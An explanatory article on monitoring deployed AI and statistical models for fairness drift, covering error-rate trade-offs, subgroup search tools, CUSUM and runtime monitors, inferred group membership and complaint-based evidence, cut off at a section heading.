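# Bias monitoring after deployment: finding newly harmed groups, feedback loops and retraining

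## What is bias monitoring after deployment, and why does a test at launch not suffice?

Bias monitoring after deployment means repeatedly measuring how an AI system's errors and decisions differ between groups of people while the system is in use. A hospital using a model to predict complications after surgery might check every quarter whether the model misses them more often in women than in men. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure, such as error rate or approval rate. Fairness drift is a change in that gap after deployment. Monitoring usually starts with race and sex, but it can cover any subgroup, meaning any set of people who share one or more recorded features, whether or not the law protects that group.

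An audit before launch measures the same gaps once, on historical or test data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it enters at least partial operation, whether or not the measurement is continuous. By that definition, a second audit a year after launch just qualifies. The paper's review of 87 papers and three workshops found a young field that is still developing a common vocabulary. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

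Many organisations stop at the launch audit. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, gives the example of a credit model that passes one. Six months later the lender retrains it or starts to serve a different region. Accuracy, which the business dashboard tracks, holds steady, but the gap in approval rates grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. This goes unnoticed because nobody is measuring the gap. The example is hypothetical, and Narla tested the monitor that the paper proposes only on simulated drift. But Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, observed real drift over ten years of surgery in US veterans' hospitals.

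### Four measures, and why they disagree

Some models flag people as likely to have an outcome, such as a disease or a loan default. A false positive is a person the model flags who does not have the outcome. A false negative is a person who has the outcome but whom the model does not flag. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
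| Flagged, has the outcome | 400 | 240 |
| Flagged, does not have it | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged, has the outcome | 100 | 60 |
| Not flagged, does not have it | 400 | 560 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 63% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags (in group B, 140 of 700), and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses (60 of 300). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome whichever group they belong to. A yes-or-no flag is a score with two values, so calibration requires, among other things, that both groups have the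 same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct.

This model has the same error rates in both groups, but its selection rates differ by 12 percentage points, and a flag is much less likely to be correct for someone in group B than for someone in group A. These differences arise because the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in A and 30% in B.

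A better-designed model would not escape the conflict unless it were perfect. Chouldechova showed that the quantities obey an identity, in which p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the developer wants flags in group B to be correct 80% of the time, as in group A, and keeps the false negative rate at 20%. By the identity, B's false positive rate must then be 3/7 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 8.6%, against 20% in A, so making flags equally reliable leaves the false positive rates unequal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. Calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not can all hold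 only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The three conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County shows how both findings can be true. In those data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect tool that passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's.

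Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, because the harm comes from being missed. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because each false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a risk score against a single threshold needs calibration. An organisation that chooses its measure after seeing the monitoring data can probably find one on which its system looks fine.

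### What an average hides

Suppose group A makes up 95% of a system's users and has an error rate of 5%, while group B makes up the other 5% and has an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. If B's error rate rises to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 6.25%. If A's error rate falls to 4.5% in the same period, the overall rate is 5.78%, and a dashboard that tracks only that figure shows almost no change.

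Chance variation makes the harm even harder to detect from the average. With 10,000 decisions a month, a rise of half a point is about one and a half times the standard error of a month-to-month comparison (the typical size of random fluctuation), which is too little to stand out. Group B's rise of ten points, measured on 500 decisions, is nearly four times its standard error, so anyone who looked at B separately would see it.

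That advantage shrinks when there are fewer decisions. At 1,000 decisions a month, only 50 concern group B, and the same deterioration raises its errors from 10 to 15, which could easily happen by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the common practice of comparing a single gap figure with a fixed limit produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and identifies a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to tell whether the system is unfair. A small organisation can leave that zone by pooling data from several months, but in this example it would take ten months to collect 500 decisions about group B, and people in B would bear the extra errors for most of that time.

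### What makes a gap drift

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes fairness drift as performance drift that differs across subpopulations. A change after deployment that hurts all groups equally does not cause fairness drift, because the performance gap between groups stays the same. Five kinds of change can affect groups unequally.

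**The mix of users can change.** *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that buys rural clinics and acquires patients unlike those its models were trained on. New users can change the gap between groups even if the model makes no errors on them. If 300 people who do not have the outcome join group B in the table, and the model correctly flags none of them, B's false positive rate drops from 20% to 14%, though the same 140 people are still wrongly flagged. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about bail decisions, where the rate falls when more defendants who would not reoffend are counted, even if the number of such defendants in detention stays the same.

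The outcome can also become more or less common within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) examines the case where only that frequency changes, while recorded features keep the same distribution among people with the outcome and among people without it. It proves that false positive and false negative rates then stay the same, while selection rates and predictive values can change. If group B's base rate in the table falls from 30% to 20%, the model flags 320 people instead of 380, and only half of those flags are correct. The selection gap grows from 12 points to 18 and the PPV gap from 17 to 30, while both error-rate gaps remain at zero. Whether this counts as fairness drift depends on the measure chosen beforehand. The proof also may not apply to the rural clinics, because their patients may have different recorded features even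 when their diagnosis is the same.

**The link between features and outcomes can change**, so that the same recorded facts about a person come to predict something different. Finlayson and colleagues mention statins, which lower the risk of heart disease and so made models trained on patients from before the drugs were common less accurate. They also describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns hospital staff of a life-threatening response to infection. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. From the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell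 by 35%.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, attribute the surge to the pandemic changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure the model's accuracy, are more cautious and point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker population on the wards. Neither publication compared groups of patients, so the episode is evidence of drift in a whole population but not of a fairness gap. People noticed the surge because nurses throughout a hospital received the extra alerts; a surge confined to 5% of patients would have been much easier to overlook. The vendor has since updated the model, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the new version's performance still varied widely between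 institutions over 227,091 hospital stays.

Labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from and is later checked against, can change after launch. According to Finlayson and colleagues, documented sepsis diagnoses rose measurably when American payers began to reimburse sepsis differently from other causes of death. Switching to a new diagnostic coding system can have a similar effect. If clinics that mostly serve one group adopt the new practice first, that group's measured error rate will change even if its patients and their care have not. This kind of change is hard to diagnose because the labels used to measure the model's errors are no longer recorded in the same way.

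Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. For about a year, the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the centre began applying the model to a much broader population, and the median jumped to 136. Among the kind of patients the model had served from the start, the median after the change was 22, so its performance for them had barely changed. A launch test on those patients could not have revealed how the model would perform in the broader population.

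A launch audit no longer describes the system in use once the model or its inputs change. A vendor may replace the algorithm behind a product, or an organisation may retrain its own. Language model providers often change their models, sometimes without involving the customer. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update to a hospital's record system can change how it defines a variable and so feed the old model different inputs.

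It is important to tell these causes apart because they need different repairs. When a disease becomes more or less common, Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed outcomes without relearning the whole model. They recommend retraining after a new treatment comes into use. A botched software update may need only a corrected definition.

### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

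The phrase "feedback loop" causes confusion in this field because writers use it for both a safeguard and a hazard. Rao and colleagues describe the safeguard, in which monitoring results feed back into better design and testing. The European Union's AI Act, in the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, warns of the hazard, which is discrimination where a system's outputs influence its inputs for future operations.

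The safeguard is a monitoring loop, a deliberate cycle of measuring, raising an alarm, diagnosing, correcting and checking again. The hazard is a self-reinforcing loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data that later trains or evaluates it, so that an error persists or grows. This term is narrower than "feedback loop" as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use it in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They apply it to any case where a decision feeds back into the system that made it, and they found that such loops sometimes reduce bias.

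A self-reinforcing feedback loop can also hide harm from monitoring. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Some of them give up on the product, the developer then collects less of their speech, and the next model serves them worse. In the earlier example, if group B's error rate stays at 30% but its share of users falls from 5% to 1% as members leave, the overall error rate falls from 6.25% to 5.25%. A dashboard that tracks only the average would show this as an improvement.

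## How can an organisation find a harmed group it did not name in advance?

An organisation can compare error rates by race and by sex every month and still miss the people its system harms, because they share a combination of features that nobody thought to check. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, using records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. A model marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend", and applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get any further.

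US employment regulators look for discrimination with the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above 0.8. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar result.

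Bommasani and colleagues then applied the same rule to each position separately. Among the positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received a disproportionate share of the disadvantaged group's applications, 26% for Black applicants and 15% for Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

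An average across jobs can hide a disparity between groups. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Suppose the model recommends 65% of group B for warehouse jobs and 35% for finance jobs, against 50% of group A for each. If B's applications are split evenly between warehouse and finance jobs, both groups average 50%, although the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.7 for finance jobs. In the pymetrics data, even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the disparities. A ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

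The company had tried to remove bias from every model before using it, but these pre-launch checks were not enough. The researchers could not measure how well recommended applicants did their jobs, so they could not say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They knew to split the data by job because US guidelines already assess hiring that way. Most organisations have no such guidance and must search for the column to split on.

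### Why the search is hard

Suppose an organisation records six features about each person, and each feature has four possible values. To define a subgroup, it can fix each feature at one of its four values or leave it open, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. One of these leaves every feature open and so covers the whole population, leaving 15,624 subgroups. A computer can quickly calculate the error rate for each, but it is harder to tell which of the subgroups that appear to have high error rates really do.

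A significance test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons, on average, where no true difference exists. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 15,624 tests, an organisation would get about 780 false alarms on average, even if its model treated everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a subgroup must then show a much larger gap to count as significant.

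Harm is hardest to detect in small subgroups. If a group's true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/n), where n is the number of cases. The table shows roughly how many percentage points above 20% a subgroup's measured error rate has to be to count as significant, assuming the comparison group is large enough that its own sampling error is negligible.

| Cases in the subgroup | Standard error | Gap needed, 1 test | Gap needed, 264 tests | Gap needed, 15,624 tests |
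|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

In a full search, a subgroup of 50 people would need an error rate of about 46% to stand out from a population error rate of 20%. Most subgroups have fewer than 50 people. Of the 15,624 subgroups, 4,096 are defined by all six features, and 10,000 records would put only two or three people in each of these on average.

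The column for 264 tests applies if the search stops at two features (24 subgroups with one fixed feature and 240 with two). This limit makes smaller gaps detectable, but harm confined to a combination of three features may go unnoticed. An organisation can also search one quarter's data freely and then test only the ten worst subgroups on the next quarter's data. A gap in a subgroup of 500 is then detectable at about 5 points instead of 8.3, but the people affected face another three months of errors.

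An organisation that can tolerate some false leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Bommasani and colleagues did this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of the 772 they could test. They point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate. That seems right to the extent that an investigation can clear a false lead, whereas nobody follows up a disparity that the correction has removed from the list.

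A search that finds nothing is also easy to misread. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited models for 16 simulated diseases. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any disease. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more between age groups, so the result was almost no evidence of whether the models treated ages alike. The paper recommends reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result. This takes no extra effort and would stop readers from mistaking Ferrara's "no-power zone" for evidence that a model treats groups equally.

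### Search methods, from SliceFinder to FairTree

Software for this kind of search appeared around 2018, mostly as a way to debug models. Its authors call a subgroup a "slice". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced SliceFinder, which takes a trained model and a set of records with known outcomes. It gives each record a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. Then it works from broad subgroups to narrow ones:

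1. It compares the average loss of each one-feature subgroup, such as everyone with a doctorate, with the average loss of everyone else.
2. It keeps a subgroup if the difference is statistically significant and also large enough. Size here means effect size, which is the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of losses within the two sets of people.
3. It adds a second feature to the subgroups that did not qualify, then a third, until it has found as many as the user asked for.

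SliceFinder produces a short list of subgroups, with the simplest and largest first. In one example, a model that predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 had an average loss of 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates. To limit false alarms, SliceFinder gives the search an allowance of error probability. Each test uses some of it and each discovery restores some. Chung and colleagues tried the tool on real and synthetic datasets.

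Step 3 has an awkward consequence. Once a broad subgroup qualifies, SliceFinder does not report narrower ones inside it. If a model is slightly worse for women in general and very much worse for older women born abroad, the list may show only "women". Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raised this objection and built a tool without the restriction. SliceLine guarantees to find the subgroups with the highest scores, where

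score = α × (subgroup's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of records / size of subgroup − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small size. The user sets the weight α. SliceLine can search exhaustively without checking every combination of features, because adding a feature never makes a subgroup larger. Once a subgroup falls below the minimum size (by default 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger), SliceLine skips everything inside it. Experiments on real datasets showed that this makes an exact search practical even for data too large for one computer's memory. SliceLine does no significance testing, but Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that the minimum size and human review of the results make false discoveries unlikely.

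The score also depends heavily on α. At α = 0.6, a subgroup that makes up half the records must account for five-sixths of all the error before its score rises above zero, and a subgroup that makes up 10% needs seven times the average error rate. At α = 0.9, the larger subgroup needs 56% of the error and the smaller one needs twice the average rate. A user looking for harm to minorities could easily set α too low to find them.

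*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) borrows a different approach from educational testing, where researchers have long checked whether an exam question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. FairTree can use a feature such as age directly, whereas SliceLine needs it cut into bands first, and a badly placed cut can hide a problem. FairTree sorts people by age, subtracts the average error from each person's error, and adds up the results in order. If the model works equally well at all ages, the running total stays near zero. If it consistently scores people under 25 too low, the total moves steadily away from zero up to age 25 and then turns back. FairTree divides the data at the point furthest from zero, provided the distance is too great to be chance. It then repeats the process within each part, correcting for the number of features it tries. The result is a tree whose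 branches describe subgroups.

A second running total, of squared errors, distinguishes two kinds of harm. An essay-grading program might mark non-native speakers consistently too low, or it might grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Debelak counts both as fairness violations. An average of signed errors would reveal only the consistently low marks.

Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine on simulated essay scores from 1 to 4. The simulations also included a version of FairTree that replaces the running total with a permutation test, which shuffles people between groups thousands of times to see what differences arise by chance. SliceLine found nothing in any condition at its default weight of 0.6, as expected from the arithmetic above, so the table shows its results at 0.9.

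| Simulated condition | FairTree, running total | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 100 records | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| False alarms, 1,000 records | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Finds a gap of 0.2 between equal halves, 500 records | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| Finds a gap of 0.25 affecting 100 of 500 records | 91% | 28% | 3% |
| Finds a gap of 0.25 affecting 50 of 500 records | 32% | 19% | 5% |

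The running-total version is clearly the best of these. SliceLine's 94% false-alarm rate is evidence against the hope that false discoveries would be rare, at least in small samples. But SliceLine was built to rank subgroups, not test them, and the inventor of its rival designed the comparison. The last row matters most for an organisation with few users from a minority. Even the best method missed a moderate harm to 50 people two times out of three. When Debelak doubled the size of the harm, FairTree found it in 94% of simulations.

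Finding a subgroup does not show why the model fails there. In one simulation, boys mostly wrote about one topic and girls about another, and the grader penalised one of the topics. FairTree detected a problem in every run but identified the right feature in only 66% of them. A team that relied on FairTree's result might waste time investigating gender when the cause was the essay topic. The evidence from real data is also thin. Debelak's demonstration on census records relied partly on planted errors.

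None of these methods can find a subgroup defined by something the organisation never recorded, such as a dialect. Complaints sometimes can.

### Tracking subgroups over time

A one-off search finds people whom the model serves badly now, but it can't show fairness drift, which is a change over time. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) presents DriftInspector, which searches for subgroups on which the model's performance has changed. During training, it lists every combination of features that covers at least a chosen share of the data. After launch, it compares the model's performance on each subgroup in the latest batch of decisions with its performance on that subgroup in a reference batch, and divides the difference by its uncertainty.

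Suppose the model was right for 475 of 500 people in a subgroup in the reference batch and for 85 of 100 in the latest one. Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%, and DriftInspector's formula gives a score of 2.8, well beyond ordinary chance for a single test. If the latest batch contains only 20 people from the subgroup and the model is right for 17, accuracy is again 85%, but the score is 1.6, which is not well beyond ordinary chance.

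The output is a ranked list that people can read. In one example with census data, women under 36 in private-sector jobs make up about 10% of the population, and their salaries rise after the model has been trained. The model's accuracy falls sharply for this group but barely changes overall. Giobergia and de Alfaro's experiments confirmed that DriftInspector can detect drifts of this kind that a check on the whole dataset misses.

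DriftInspector's list of subgroups dates from training, so it may never include a group that was rare then, such as the rural patients who arrive when an urban hospital buys new clinics. An organisation would have to rebuild the list regularly. DriftInspector also declares drift when any one subgroup passes the limit, so with thousands of subgroups the limit must be high to avoid frequent false alarms.

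Monitoring adds a second source of false alarms, because the organisation keeps testing as new data come in. Suppose a bank tests one fairness gap at the 5% level on each month's decisions, and the model is fair. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the bank instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the risk grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. Even so, ten equally spaced tests raise it from 5% to about 19%.

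The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) is an old answer from industrial quality control. It makes one decision from the accumulated evidence instead of a fresh decision at each reading:

S = max(0, S + gap − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here k is the gap the organisation considers tolerable, and h is how much excess must build up before an alarm. In an example with k = 0.03 and h = 0.08, S starts at zero and four monthly readings of the gap are 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07.

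| Reading | Gap | S + gap − k | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09, alarm |

No single gap reached 0.08, so a fixed limit at that level would not have triggered an alert. A reading below k lowers S, but never below zero, so a long run of low readings cannot mask later harm. S detects a gap in only one direction, so the organisation needs a second sum if the gap might reverse and harm the other group.

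Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on 48 simulated streams of patients, with three randomly generated streams for each of 16 diseases. They tracked the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. At the twentieth reading, they began lowering the model's scores for the uninsured and Medicaid patients, so that it missed more who were ill. They set the alarm threshold, h, at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap across eight earlier readings.

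| h (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 readings | 59 | 10 readings |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 readings | 27 | 21 readings |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 readings | 11 | 52 readings |

With a delay of 2.5 readings, the model scores about 3,000 more patients before the alarm. The averages leave out the shifts that the monitor never caught, so they make strict settings look better than they are. An interval of 21 readings between false alarms seems acceptable only for a single stream, because a hospital that watched 100 subgroups at that setting would get about five false alarms at every reading.

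At the middle setting, the errors unexpectedly depended much more on the random seed than on the disease. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In the seed with most of the missed shifts, the gap had fluctuated more during the early readings, which raised h and made the real shift harder to detect. Part of the problem is that a standard deviation estimated from only eight readings is typically off by about a quarter. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not carry over to another. Hospitals would need to set it on their own data and reset it whenever their patients change, yet such changes are among the things the monitor is meant to detect. Because all the patients were simulated, the figures show how the method can fail but not how often it would fail in a real hospital.

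### What a runtime monitor can guarantee

Computer scientists who verify running programs have tried to make continual checking more reliable, using monitors that update an estimate and its margin of error after every decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. A "pointwise sound" monitor gives an interval that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment. The 5% risk of error applies again at each update, so a monitor that runs for long enough will almost surely be wrong at some point. A "uniformly sound" monitor gives intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however long it runs, so staff can check it as often as they like without increasing the risk.

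That protection makes the estimate less precise. Cano and colleagues give formulas for both margins in the simplest case, a single rate that never changes. After 1,000 decisions, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for the pointwise monitor and 9.4 for the uniform one. After 10,000, the margins are 1.4 and 3.1 points. A fairness gap has a wider margin because it combines the uncertainty of two rates.

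Assuming an unchanging rate is a serious limitation when drift is a concern. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can guarantee an estimate of long-run fairness if the process may change in any way. They also describe how the simple monitor can fail, using a process that tosses a coin which lands heads 90% of the time and very rarely swaps it for one that lands heads 10% of the time, or back. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, but during the first long spell the monitor would report a bias with high confidence.

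Other monitors relax this assumption but depend on different ones. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) allows the system to move between hidden states, provided that it has already settled into a stable long-run pattern and that someone knows a limit on how long settling takes. Its monitors updated in less than a millisecond after each observation, so speed is no obstacle. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) covers populations that change in response to decisions. In its lending example, the monitor tracks the difference in average credit score between two groups. This requires exact information about how each event changes the averages, which few lenders have. In the example, a repaid loan raises one person's score by a point and so raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N.

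An organisation therefore has to choose between a strong, uniform guarantee under conditions that may not hold and CUSUM, which requires less but whose false-alarm rate has to be found by trial on local data. The uniform guarantee is attractive for a measure that should stay constant, such as the selection rate of an unchanged model on a stable population. When the population is shifting, most organisations probably could not meet the guarantee's conditions.

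### When nobody recorded the group

All of this requires the organisation to know who belongs to which group, and often it does not. In the hiring study, only 40% of applicants had reported their race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues left out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They expect their figures to understate the harm, because they could not count affected people who gave no answer or examine positions with too few answers.

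Self-report is still the best source for most purposes, because people's own account of their identity is generally more accurate than a formula's estimate. But those who answer may differ from those who do not. If people who expect discrimination tend to leave the question blank, the data may miss exactly the experiences that monitoring is meant to detect.

Instead of asking everyone, an organisation can ask a random sample of users for consent to use their answers only in fairness checks, and keep those answers away from the model and the staff who make decisions. Random selection avoids bias in who is asked, but the results may still be distorted if people who refuse differ from those who agree. Collecting enough answers from a small group is also slow. If a group makes up 5% of users and 40% of those asked agree, the organisation must ask 25,000 people to get 500 members of the group.

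The third option is to infer race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses US census figures to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, given their surname and address. It starts with the racial make-up of people who have that surname and adjusts it by where each group lives. In an invented example, 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and the share of the country's Black residents who live in a certain neighbourhood is four times the share of its white residents who live there. The weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that a person with this surname and address is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63%.

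Labelling such a person Black will be wrong 37% of the time, and these mistakes distort the measured fairness gap. Suppose a model's true error rates are 20% for group B and 5% for group A, a gap of 15 points. If a fifth of those labelled B really belong to A, and one in twenty of those labelled A belongs to B, the measured rates are 17% and 5.75%, and the gap shrinks to about 11 points. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group avoids assigning a single label, but the probabilities can be wrong for a particular set of customers.

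BISG's mistakes can also make the gap look larger than it is. BISG tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those people are also wealthier than other Black customers and the model serves them better, the people BISG labels Black will on average be worse served than Black customers as a whole, so the measured gap may be too large. Marriage and adoption can also give someone a surname that points to the wrong group. BISG is therefore better suited to a first look at a large population than to conclusions about a small subgroup or decisions about an individual. It cannot identify disability or religion, and it could not have supplied the data missing from the hiring study, because the researchers had no access to applicants' names.

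### When outcomes arrive late

An organisation can calculate error rates only after it learns the outcomes, which takes time. Giobergia and de Alfaro assume that outcomes become available gradually. That works well for online advertising, where a click or a purchase follows within minutes or days, but a borrower may take years to default on a loan. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 monitor simplifies this by treating repayment as if it happened at the same step as the loan.

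A delay in learning outcomes adds to the time before an alarm. In the CUSUM example, suppose that each reading covers one month of loans and that the lender must wait a year to learn who defaulted. The alarm at the fourth reading then comes sixteen months after the first of those loans. By that time, the lender has made another year of decisions with the same model.

Incomplete outcomes can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that about 1% of loans default in each month after approval, in every group. Group A's loans are on average twelve months old. Group B consists of new customers, whose loans are on average six months old. A simple count would show default rates of about 12% for A and 6% for B, as if the model had been too harsh on B. Newly arrived groups nearly always have younger records, so this mistake is most likely with the people for whom monitoring matters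 most. The lender can avoid it by comparing loans of the same age, for instance by counting only defaults within six months of approval and leaving out loans that have not yet reached six months. This measure is narrower than the one the lender cares about, but it is available sooner and is comparable across groups.

A hospital has a related problem if it learns about complications sooner for some patients than for others. Complications treated at the same hospital appear in its records within days, while those treated at a distant clinic may appear weeks later or never. Waiting for a fixed period helps with late records but not with missing ones, so the hospital also needs to check what share of each group has any follow-up.

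While it waits for outcomes, an organisation can monitor data it has immediately, such as selection rates, the spread of scores and the share of records with missing inputs. The hiring study found its disparities from recommendations alone. But these early measures cannot show whether the model's mistakes affect one group more than others. That requires outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

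## What can reports from affected people show?

An organisation without data on outcomes or group membership may still receive complaints. A single complaint reveals little about fairness, because someone refused a loan cannot tell whether the bank also refused similar applicants. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* for collecting such reports over time and analysing them together. Vaccine regulators already do this, but the researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

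Many complaint systems handle each complaint separately and never analyse them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. That may help the person who complained, but it does not show whether the bank treats a whole group badly. Academic researchers who analysed the complaints together did find worrying trends.

### From a share of reports to a risk of harm

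Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants and files 17.5% of the complaints, the ratio is 1.75. The method flags the group once there is enough evidence that the ratio exceeds a chosen factor, β. The lender needs to know each complainant's group and each group's share of all applicants, but not every applicant's group.

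Bayes' rule connects this ratio to harm. Write G for belonging to the group, R for filing a report and Y for suffering the harm. The rule gives

P(G | R) = P(R | G) × P(G) / P(R)

and dividing both sides by P(G) gives

P(G | R) / P(G) = P(R | G) / P(R)

The left side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. The right side is the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. A group can have a high reporting rate because it suffers more harm or because it files more reports for the same amount of harm. Let ρ be the number of reports per harmed person in the whole population, P(R)/P(Y), and let ρ_G be the same figure for the group. Then

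relative risk = P(Y | G) / P(Y) = (share of reports / share of users) ÷ (ρ_G / ρ)

Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmed person. If a group files at least 1.75 times the average number of reports per member, its risk of harm must then be at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25).

The weak point is the 1.25, an assumption that the reports cannot confirm. If the group files twice the average number of reports per harmed person, a ratio of 1.75 means that its risk is below average, at 0.875 times the average.

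### A test that staff can check after every report

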